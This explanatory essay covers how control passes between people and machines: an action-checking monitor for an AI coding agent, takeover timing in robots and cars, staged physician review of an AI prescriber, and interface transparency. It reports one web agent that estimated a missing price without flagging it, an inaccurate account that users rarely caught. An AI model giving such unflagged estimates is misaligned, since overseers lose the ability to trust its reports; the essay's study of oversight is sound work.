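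In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate AI model checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval.

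This check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. Requiring the human testers' approval as well would have blocked only 6 more. Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant requests for approval are unsafe but points out that auto mode still let through 11 per cent. Anthropic itself recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

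## Choosing a mode and passing control between person and machine

A team can choose a mode for each job instead of one for the whole system, for example by reviewing only the high-stakes changes and letting software settle the rest. Designers of robots and vehicles can do the same, but they also have to plan how control will pass between person and machine, because the best arrangement may change within seconds.

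### What decides the choice

The choice of mode depends mainly on time, information, workload and the consequences of a mistake. Giving control to the machine makes more sense when harm could occur quickly, signals take a long time to travel, or the operator is busy or looks after many machines. Serious or permanent mistakes favour a human decision, provided that the person knows something the machine doesn't and has time to use it.

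For the tunnel robot, a designer might divide the jobs like this:

| Job | What decides it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Staying off the lining when the current surges | There are about two seconds to react | The robot has control |
| Photographing 200 metres of lining | The work is long and dull, and the robot can retake a bad picture | The robot works alone and the operator checks the pictures |
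| Entering a side passage | The cable could snag and strand the robot, but the robot can wait | The operator must approve |
| Judging whether a crack is dangerous | The operator knows the tunnel's repair history | The operator decides |

The factors can conflict. Suppose a pump starts by accident and its intake begins to pull the robot in. Losing the robot would be expensive and permanent, which favours asking the operator, but there may be only two seconds to act. The robot has to act without asking, since an operator who can't respond in time adds no safety. The company can still use the operator's judgement before the mission, when deciding in what situations the robot may use full thrust even if it scrapes the lining.

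### The timing test

A person can guard against a hazard only if

round-trip delay + reaction time + machine response time ≤ time available.

The round-trip delay is the time it takes for the picture to reach the operator and for the command to get back to the machine. The time available runs from the first sign of the hazard to the last moment when the machine could still avoid harm.

Suppose a surge will push the tunnel robot into the lining in 2 seconds. The operator, in an office 300 kilometres away, has a round-trip delay of 0.6 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to react, so a command would reach the robot after 2.1 seconds, and the thrusters would then need time to respond. The robot must therefore guard against surges by itself, even if the operator controls everything else.

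Designers can sometimes shorten the delay or give the operator more time. Moving the operator back to the van would remove nearly all the delay and leave half a second for the thrusters. Slowing the robot down gives the operator more time to respond to obstacles ahead. If its sonar detects a beam 1 metre away, the operator has 2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second but 4 seconds at 0.25 metres per second. However, halving the speed doubles the survey time and doesn't help with a surge.

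Reaction time is the hardest number to estimate. A second and a half is reasonable for an operator watching the screen with a hand on the stick. An operator looking after five other robots has to notice the problem first, which took minutes in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation.

Real cars can request a takeover far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports trials in which one car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. The paper cites a typical reaction time of 2.72 seconds, about five times as long. A driver who was already watching the lane might have caught the drift sooner, but one who relied on the request would not have had time to react.

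The test treats the person's reaction as a single number, whereas Hajnorouzi and colleagues use a simulated driver. If their software finds no safe strategy for the automation, designers can give the machine more powers or refine the model of the driver.

### Who starts the handover

Drivers often take control without being asked. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. They selected 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following from recordings of 364 drivers, excluding takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

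Researchers studying what prompts drivers to step in measured how fast the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, divided by the distance left. They also built a model of how drivers brake after a takeover and applied it to the moments before one. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model would have allowed, that is, when it braked later than a person would. This measure only slightly improved predictions of when a takeover would happen, so drivers respond to other things as well.

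Sometimes the driver had better information than the car. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, including 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30 per cent of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. The recordings don't show whether a sensor or another part of the system was at fault.

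A machine starts a handover by sending a takeover request. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let its driver lie back and sleep. To hand back control, it raised the seat, sounded a tone and announced that automation would end in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. If the driver had not taken over by then, the car stopped. With this fallback, the car never depends entirely on the driver waking up, although stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

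Most experiments allow far less time. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* gave drivers 4 or 5 seconds at speeds of 60 to 100 km/h, and *Highly automated driving* gave them 8 seconds. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes considerable debate over whether 5 or 6 seconds is enough or whether drivers need 7 or 8, and settles on 7.

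A longer warning isn't always possible. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 190 metres in 7 seconds and over 800 metres in 30. A map can show that the motorway ends in 800 metres, but the car's sensors are unlikely to detect a crashed lorry from that far away. A car can therefore let its driver sleep only if it can deal with sudden hazards by itself.

Control can also pass from the person to the machine. In *Highly automated driving*, the driver could switch on automation only when the car made it available. This prevents the driver from handing over a job the car can't do. A machine may also take control against the person's will, which needs a stronger justification than a voluntary handover.

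### How long drivers take

Takeover times vary so much that a single average is of little use. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the overall average was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another set of 1,143 takeovers, the averages for four car manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Times measured in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, according to the review.

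Some of the variation reflects urgency, since drivers take longer when nothing is wrong. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average of 2.72 seconds would leave many drivers without enough time. The slowest drivers matter most for safety, so designers need the whole distribution of takeover times.

Laboratory experiments may also make people look quicker to take over than they would be on the road. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology put people in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h and kept them busy with a memory task. Each person went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. The random timing stopped people from predicting the exact moment, but they knew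 a request would come within a minute. A commuter who hasn't had a request for six months would probably be less prepared.

A driver who takes over quickly may not take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), another simulator study, measured both the speed and the quality of takeovers. Drivers who understood the traffic situation better responded faster, especially with reflexive actions. Spare mental capacity had a greater overall effect on quality, including how well the car followed its path and how drivers rated the takeover. A loud alarm might therefore get a driver's hands on the wheel quickly without improving what the driver does next.

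If a car could predict that a driver would respond slowly, it could send the takeover request earlier. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict reaction times from pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover. They ran 168 simulator trials with 42 people, but only 108 trials from 27 people were valid. A car that relied on such a measure would need a safe default for when it had no usable data.

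### What happens after the driver takes over

Taking control doesn't end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Across all takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

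That sounds worse than it is. Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/c²,

where s is the distance, c is the closing speed and b is how quickly braking reduces the closing speed. It starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. In the example above, that is 10²/30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared.

Suppose the driver brakes more gently, at 2 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. The car stops closing in after 5 seconds, with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision falls from 3 seconds to about 2.2 before rising again. A falling time to collision is therefore normal at the start of a successful takeover.

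Even so, many takeovers left little margin. Of the cases of rapid closing, 40 per cent had a time to collision below 2 seconds after the takeover, and 17 per cent needed braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the takeovers that began with the car closing in were still unresolved after 5 seconds. They argue that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger after the driver takes control. This seems right, because the margin is smallest just after the switch.

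### When taking over is worth it

A person who has time to take over still has to judge whether it is worthwhile. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision, based on a model called Flip-Team. In the model, only one party has control at a time, and both act to minimize a total penalty that includes poor performance and the effort and risk of switching.

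Suppose the machine has control. Let D be the advantage of human control, meaning how much lower the future costs would be if the person had control instead. Let h be the cost of switching to the person, such as the effort of working out what is going on, and let p be the probability that the override occurs. An attempt to take over costs h and brings an average benefit of p·D, so it pays when

D > h/p.

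If the advantage is 10 and the loss from switching is 3, p must exceed 0.3. At p = 0.2, the average benefit is 2, less than the loss. Whether the same operator should step in might depend on whether they are alert or tired.

This rule applies when the machine doesn't ask for help. If it asks and the person agrees, the handover is certain to happen, but the machine's switching cost, a, is added to the person's. If a is 2, an agreed handover saves 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. Stepping in unasked saves the person 10p − 3 on average, which is better only if p is above 0.8. In this example, asking for help is better than leaving the operator to step in, unless the operator is very reliable.

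As Banik and Hovakimyan explain their rule, the machine keeps control whenever acting alone wouldn't benefit the person, and an agreed handover requires D to exceed both h/p and a/(1 − p). This rules out some worthwhile handovers. At p = 0.2, h/p is 15, so the machine would keep control when the advantage D is 10, although an agreed handover would save 5. Comparing D with h + a, which is 5 here, would identify such cases.

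The meaning of p also differs between papers. *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as the likelihood that the person will choose to intervene. A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026), defines it as the chance that an attempt succeeds. Raising p requires different remedies under the two definitions. An alarm might help an inattentive operator, while an operator whose commands arrive too late needs a faster link.

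Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated four-rotor drone that could move only up and down and had to descend to a target height within 3 seconds. The "human" was a second computer controller that corrected errors more forcefully. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, which is 6 per cent lower than when the simulated human always had control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than when the machine did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which don't match its results.

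A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error was large, did worst, at 55.3. Bad timing seems a likelier cause than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, because this rule switched less often than Flip-Team, 0.92 times per run compared with 1.8. In the companion paper's lane-keeping simulation, Flip-Team lowered a limit on the worst-case cost by almost 19 per cent compared with leaving the machine in control, but by only about 1 per cent compared with leaving the human in control.

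No real operator took part, and Banik and Hovakimyan set p by hand instead of calibrating it on real behaviour. They suggest estimating it by counting how often an operator steps in when the machine has control and hasn't asked for help. But an operator who sees no reason to step in would look the same as one who has stopped watching. The model is more useful for thinking about overrides than for choosing settings for a real machine. It shows that the authority to override helps little if the person is unlikely to use it in time.

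### Losing track of the mode

Flip-Team assumes that both parties know who has control. In practice, a person may think the machine is in one mode when it is in another, which researchers call mode confusion. Nobody may be steering if the person wrongly thinks the machine has control, and the two may work against each other if the person doesn't realize that it does.

Suppose the tunnel robot normally keeps its distance from the lining, but a sharp push on the stick turns this function off. The operator pushes hard to get past a cable, then lets go and looks away to write a note. The robot drifts towards the lining, which might take ten seconds. That would easily pass the timing test, but even if the operator notices the drift, they may not react until they realise that the robot won't correct itself.

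Drivers can make similar mistakes. According to Wang and Zhou, pressing the accelerator may temporarily override the assistance or switch it off, depending on the car. A driver might press it to close a gap in traffic and then lift their foot, expecting the car to go back to following the vehicle ahead. If they are in an unfamiliar model, perhaps a rental, the assistance may have switched off, leaving nobody in control of the speed.

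The system's recorded status can also lag behind a change of control. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act while the system still registered as engaged. The typical overlap was 0.08 seconds, too short to confuse anyone by itself. Wang and Zhou didn't ask drivers what mode they thought they were in, so their data can't show how common mode confusion is.

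Clear rules for switching reduce the risk. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers who had taken control kept it until they switched the automation on again. This is less convenient but easy to remember. Another sensible rule is that whoever has control keeps it until the other party accepts. Flip-Team uses this rule when the person hands over to the machine, so control passes only if both act. The rule can't apply to every emergency, and a machine that gets no answer still needs a fallback such as stopping.

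### Loosening supervision in stages

Some handovers take months. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review its work in three stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
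| Up to the 500th | Review every case after the AI has issued the prescription |
| Later patients | Review a weekly sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also describes weekly samples in the last stage, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) puts the sample at 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

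On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the pilot program moves from level 5, where the computer needs approval, to level 7, where it acts and reports afterwards. Reviewing a prescription afterwards can't prevent the first harm, so it makes sense only if mistakes are mild and physicians can correct them. Nolla's system chooses from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. A patient whose skin becomes irritated can stop using the treatment. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a drug that could cause permanent damage after one dose.

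According to ABC News, the pilot's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. Moving to a looser stage requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser called the first hundred patients critically important, in addition to the more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand.

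A hundred patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. The first stage also tests the AI and the physicians together, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. How often the physicians agree with the AI is therefore better evidence about the AI than the absence of injuries.

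Agreement is an imperfect measure because a physician who sees one reasonable recommendation after another may start approving them out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did with commands. ABC News reports that two physicians review each prescription independently in the first stage, which should reduce this risk. The 95 per cent target is not very demanding, though, since Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

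Sampling makes rare errors harder to find. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 200, physicians who review a random 10 per cent have only about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of that month's five mistakes. The rule that physicians must review every case with a side effect is therefore important, but it covers only problems that patients notice and report.

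Other pilot programs in Utah also start with close review. For one system that renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a clinician to review the first 250 requests, and signs of danger such as suicidality trigger an immediate review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that another renewal system, made by Doctronic, was still in its first stage after five months of results. The system's decisions generally matched those of physicians, but the sample was small and the company's physicians supplied the data.

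The conditions that ABC News lists for Nolla's pilot cover only when to advance to the next stage. A rule for returning to an earlier stage would be just as useful. For example, if agreement fell below 95 per cent in the last stage, physicians could go back to approving every prescription until they found the cause.

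## What each mode requires of the interface and of the machine's role

Each mode requires a different interface, and an interface for the wrong mode can leave people unable to do their job. A physician who reviews an AI's prescription needs the patient's details and a way to reject the prescription. An operator who steers the tunnel robot by joystick needs an up-to-date picture and controls that respond quickly. A supervisor who has only live video of the lining, however sharp, can't see which stretch the robot plans to skip.

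### What the operator needs in each mode

Designers often aim for a transparent interface, but "transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In teleoperation, the interface should let the operator work as if the machine weren't there, which short delays, good feedback and an immersive view all help to achieve. When the machine makes decisions, the interface should show the operator what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

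The table below covers the four modes and adds a guardian, a machine that stays silent until it detects danger. A guardian can accompany any of the modes.

| Mode | What the operator must see | What the operator must be able to do | What the machine becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The plan as the machine will carry it out, its progress, and anything that has gone wrong | Set goals and limits, change the plan, stop the run | An executor of plans |
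| Teleoperation | The machine's surroundings, and how old the picture is | Steer continuously, stop | An extension of the operator's hands |
| Shared control | Where the machine is trying to go and how hard it is pushing | Steer, resist the machine, switch off its help | A co-driver |
| Near-autonomous operation | The question, the scene, and what the machine will do if nobody answers | Answer, suggest something else, report that the picture is unclear, end the run | An agent that asks |
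| Any mode with a guardian | Whether the guardian is working and, once it has acted, why | Depends on who has the final authority | A guardian |

An executor can have very simple controls if its orders are simple. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, pilots are likely to treat even an advanced autopilot as part of the plane's controls, setting a heading much as they might select a floor in a lift. A heading has only one meaning, but an order to photograph 200 metres of lining leaves details for the robot to fill in, so the operator also needs to see how it has done so.

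Communications of the ACM recommends thinking of a machine that helps a person with a task as a co-pilot, who takes direction from the pilot and has only the duties the pilot assigns. In shared control, the machine also acts on the same steering wheel as the driver, so the driver has to notice at once when the two steer differently, for example by feeling force on the wheel.

Some systems offer several modes. Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser, lets its user edit the plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve irreversible actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use it. When it stopped for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action. Some also wanted to go back to the step that went wrong, fix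 it and let the system continue from there. Robotaxi agents could probably use similar options.

A guardian's interface is hard to design because the operator almost never sees the guardian intervene. Silence could mean that there is no danger or that mud has covered the sensor, so the operator needs some sign that the guardian is working.

Designers also have to decide how forcefully a guardian should step in. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks seven degrees of assertiveness: doing nothing, displaying information, highlighting it, recommending an action, interrupting until the user responds, stopping the work, and taking over. The paper advises keeping assertiveness to a minimum, because a forceful interruption can do a lot of harm when it is wrong. A guardian on the tunnel robot could highlight an approaching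 beam on the sonar display, then sound an alarm, and use the thrusters only if the operator didn't respond. In a surge that leaves two seconds to react, it would have to use the thrusters immediately.

### Coactive design

Many jobs don't fit a single mode from start to finish. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for working out what the interface must provide at each step. The designer splits the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as a skill or a piece of information. For each subtask, the designer then picks a possible performer, treats the other parties as possible helpers, and gives each of them a colour:

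| Colour | Meaning for the performer | Meaning for a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Has to help, or the work won't get done |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The colours show where one party has to rely on another and where help is optional. Designers choose which of these relationships to support, then derive three kinds of requirement from them. Each party must be able to observe what matters about the other and the surroundings, predict what the other will do, and direct the other with an order or just a warning.

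The robot in Fong's 2001 thesis, for example, could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one, and a person could help it decide. The person therefore had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before driving on, and the answer had to affect what it did next. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided by itself.

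Johnson and colleagues used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and open a valve. Their analysis of picking up the hose went roughly like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the interface must provide |
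|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Can do it easily on video | A picture, and a way to tell the robot where the hose is |
| Walk to it | Can | Can show where to stand, but the delay prevents help with balance | A way to mark the spot |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | A preview of the arm's movement, and a way to correct it |
| Check the grip | Can't | Can, from a suitable angle | A view around the hand, and a pause before the robot continues |

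The operator showed the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose into a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the virtual hose later drifted away from the real one on the video, the operator could tell that the robot's estimate of its own position was off. Dragging the virtual hose back corrected the error. The operator made 34 such adjustments.

The operator could also pose a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach that position. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands and controlled the joints individually for the other 1 per cent. Without those joint commands, the team would have failed three of its five runs, so how often people use a control is a poor guide to whether they need it.

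The table also helps explain why the team had trouble automating the grasp and lift. They had recorded a successful attempt as a script for the robot to replay, but the script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to do so. Replaying the script one step at a time let the operator spot a bad grip, but the only remedy was to abort and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 scripts during the five hose runs, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered every time.

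The team won the contest with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways and the winners had also worked hard on their walking software. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The script is more convincing evidence that the operator's involvement mattered, because the same team tried the same job with and without that involvement.

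### How much of its reasoning a machine should show

Johnson and colleagues warn that showing too much information can be as bad as showing too little. In many experiments on how much to show, software recommends a plan for unmanned vehicles and a person decides whether to follow it.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), software recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. With more transparency, people performed better, trusted the software more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found such increases.

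Reviews disagree about how general the benefit of transparency is. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found a promising trend towards better performance and a better grasp of the situation, without extra workload, when people judged a machine's proposals or supervised it. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

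Newer experiments suggest where the benefit comes from. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. A recommender picked the better vehicle 80 per cent of the time. The basic display showed how much each factor mattered for the mission. A fuller display added charts of how the recommender had scored the vehicles, including the effect of conditions such as rain along the route.

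The fuller display did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either of the researchers' two new experiments. When the researchers pooled these with four earlier experiments, they found that the fuller display made people faster and more trusting, and lowered their workload. People accepted good advice more often but were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the recommender.

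Suppose the recommender gives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. With the basic display, an operator accepts 68 of the good ones and rejects 12 of the bad ones, which makes 80 correct decisions. With the fuller display, the operator accepts 74 of the good ones and still rejects 12 of the bad ones. Accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, but eight bad plans go ahead either way, so the improvement would matter little if a bad plan could kill people.

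People may have missed the recommender's mistakes partly because the mistakes were hard to spot. If it overlooked rain on a route, the only sign on the chart was a missing rain symbol, which people could notice only by comparing the chart with the map.

Researchers have tried several remedies, with limited success. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the display for each mission. Participants chose the fuller one 41 per cent of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), a study of 142 students, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues removed the recommendation and left only the supporting information. The students became better at detecting errors in that information, but they chose vehicles more slowly and less accurately.

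*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing how confident the machine is did not improve accuracy either. Graphics may be better than text, since *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes faster decisions and lower workload to graphics, although people still didn't reject more bad advice. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that some people can use the extra information better than others, which might matter for choosing and training operators.

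Mistakes are also hard to catch when a software agent does a job with many steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use Magentic-UI to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the system couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

In a second study, twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the system's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. The exact gap means little because each summary came with different tasks. In a final study, twelve people using a new interface based on the checklist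 found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the system's answer.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a system that lets people question and redirect an agent at each step. Users who checked more carefully trusted the output more, which is encouraging only if the output deserved their trust.

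Jalaeian and colleagues suggest another approach in their fourteen heuristics for designing joint work. Since a machine can't reliably tell when it has misread the world, the display should show the evidence beside the machine's interpretation of it. For example, the tunnel robot's operator could see the raw sonar image with a box around everything the software counts as an obstacle. The operator would then notice a beam the software had missed much more easily than if the display only listed obstacles.

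Other heuristics include making the current mode clear, making the machine's next action predictable, and leaving people enough time to get more involved when necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of comments from practitioners, but acknowledge that the heuristics still need testing in practice. The most contentious heuristic is that people must always be able to take full control, which could stop a guardian from acting against an operator's mistake.

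### Whether to call a machine a teammate

Johnson and colleagues want robots to be less like teleoperated tools and more like teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the choice between tool and teammate to the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership between people and computers, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend the abilities of the people controlling them.

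Supporters of the word "teammate" point to the way partners adjust to each other. An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, compares joint work to a duet, which differs from a solo even if the music is the same. Partners have obligations to each other, such as helping when necessary and not taking more than their share of a limited resource. Designers have to build the machine to support this. For example, an operator can't help a robot navigate if its software doesn't accept outside guidance. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) adds that some researchers don't think a teammate has to be human-like or perform perfectly.

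Critics reply that the word implies a standing that machines lack. In the book extract *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that computers are not responsible participants, and prefers to call devices that people control "tele-bots". Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, warns that treating robots as teammates can create false expectations of their responsibility. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects that describing AI as a collaborator also denies credit to the people whose labour it depends on. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* quotes Sarkar's remark that nobody would speak of "carpenter-hammer collaboration".

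The hammer is a poor comparison for the robot in the hose task, because the person working with the robot needs it to pause for checks and show when it can't reach its target. But the objection about responsibility is sound. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a fatal accident in 2018 in which a self-driving Uber car failed to identify a person with a bike and didn't brake. The person behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the car couldn't share the blame as a human teammate could have.

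People may blame a human more when the partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about mistakes for which two partners were jointly responsible. Participants held a person more responsible if the partner was an AI than if it was another person, although they had no good reason to blame either partner. The paper calls this a positive side effect, but it is positive only if the person had the authority and ability to prevent the mistake. Because the studies compared AI partners with human ones, they can't show whether the word "teammate" itself affects blame.

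In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who thought of a language model as a teammate found it harder to justify decisions and to say who was responsible for errors. They still found it useful to think of the model this way when brainstorming, as long as a person made the final judgement.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes modeling human-machine teams on a military dog and its handler rather than on a team of equals. This model fits better because a dog and handler adjust closely to each other, but only the handler is accountable for the outcome. Under this proposal, handlers would also view the AI as an agent while understanding that it isn't one. That would be hard in combat, and Robert warns that emotional attachment can lead people to misuse robots.

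The word "team" also makes research harder to apply. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) found that studies of human-AI "teams" covered arrangements as different as advice, coordination and oversight. Only 20 of 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, so a designer who reads that a team did well may not learn which interface to copy. Designers can let people and machines adjust to each other without calling them a team. A table like the one for the hose task already shows who can do each subtask and who can help, and it could include a column for the person responsible for the result.

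## When a machine is justified in overriding a person

Suppose the tunnel robot's operator steers it towards a side passage, and its software calculates that a pump intake lies just inside. Stopping the robot could be a mistake for either of two reasons. The intake may not exist, since an old pipe can look much the same on sonar. Or the operator may know about the intake and want a close look at its grille, even at some risk to the robot. Better sensors would help prevent mistakes about the facts but do little to prevent mistakes about what the operator wants, because that information has to come mainly from the operator.

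### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Human-centred automation, a common principle in human factors, requires that people have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is right depends on the circumstances, because people can't always use their authority in time. They also doubt that it is wise to blame a driver for an accident that left almost no time to act, just because the driver had full authority.

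A driver can fail to take a necessary action, as when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver is distracted and does nothing. A driver can also start a wrong action, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind.

In the braking case, the car's computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is already braking. If the driver isn't, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Let d be the chance that it recognises a real danger, n the chance that it recognises that the driver isn't braking, and r the chance that a warned driver responds properly in time. If the two checks fail independently of each other, the share of accidents prevented is

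d · n · r with a warning, and d · n with automatic braking.

Inagaki and Sheridan give formulas without numbers, so these figures are only illustrative. If d is 0.95, n is 0.99 and 70 per cent of drivers heed the warning in time (r = 0.7), warnings prevent 66 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. The difference comes entirely from drivers who ignore the warning or respond too late. Braking can't do worse than warning on this measure, because r is never more than 1.

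The computer can also step in when it shouldn't. If it doesn't detect that the driver is already braking, the car may slow down a little more than the driver expected. This should be rare, since a car can easily detect when its brake pedal is pressed. A false activation, in which the computer brakes when there is no danger, is more serious because a vehicle behind could hit the car. A false warning does less immediate harm but makes drivers trust the system less.

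The calculation may overstate how well the computer performs. Fog makes both drivers and cameras more likely to miss a stopped lorry. A computer that detects 95 per cent of all dangers may therefore detect a smaller share of those that drivers miss, which are the only ones that matter here. Designers need to measure d in the conditions in which drivers tend to miss dangers.

### Blocking a lane change

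For lane changes, the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to move over, such as more frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. If it finds a car approaching, it can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that turning takes more force (a soft limit), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (a hard limit).

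Suppose the computer detects 85 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of approaching cars. Suppose also that 70 per cent of drivers heed a warning and 85 per cent give way when the steering wheel stiffens.

| Response | Dangerous lane changes prevented | What happens if the lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 57% | The driver hears a pointless warning |
| Soft limit | 69% | The driver has to push harder to change lanes |
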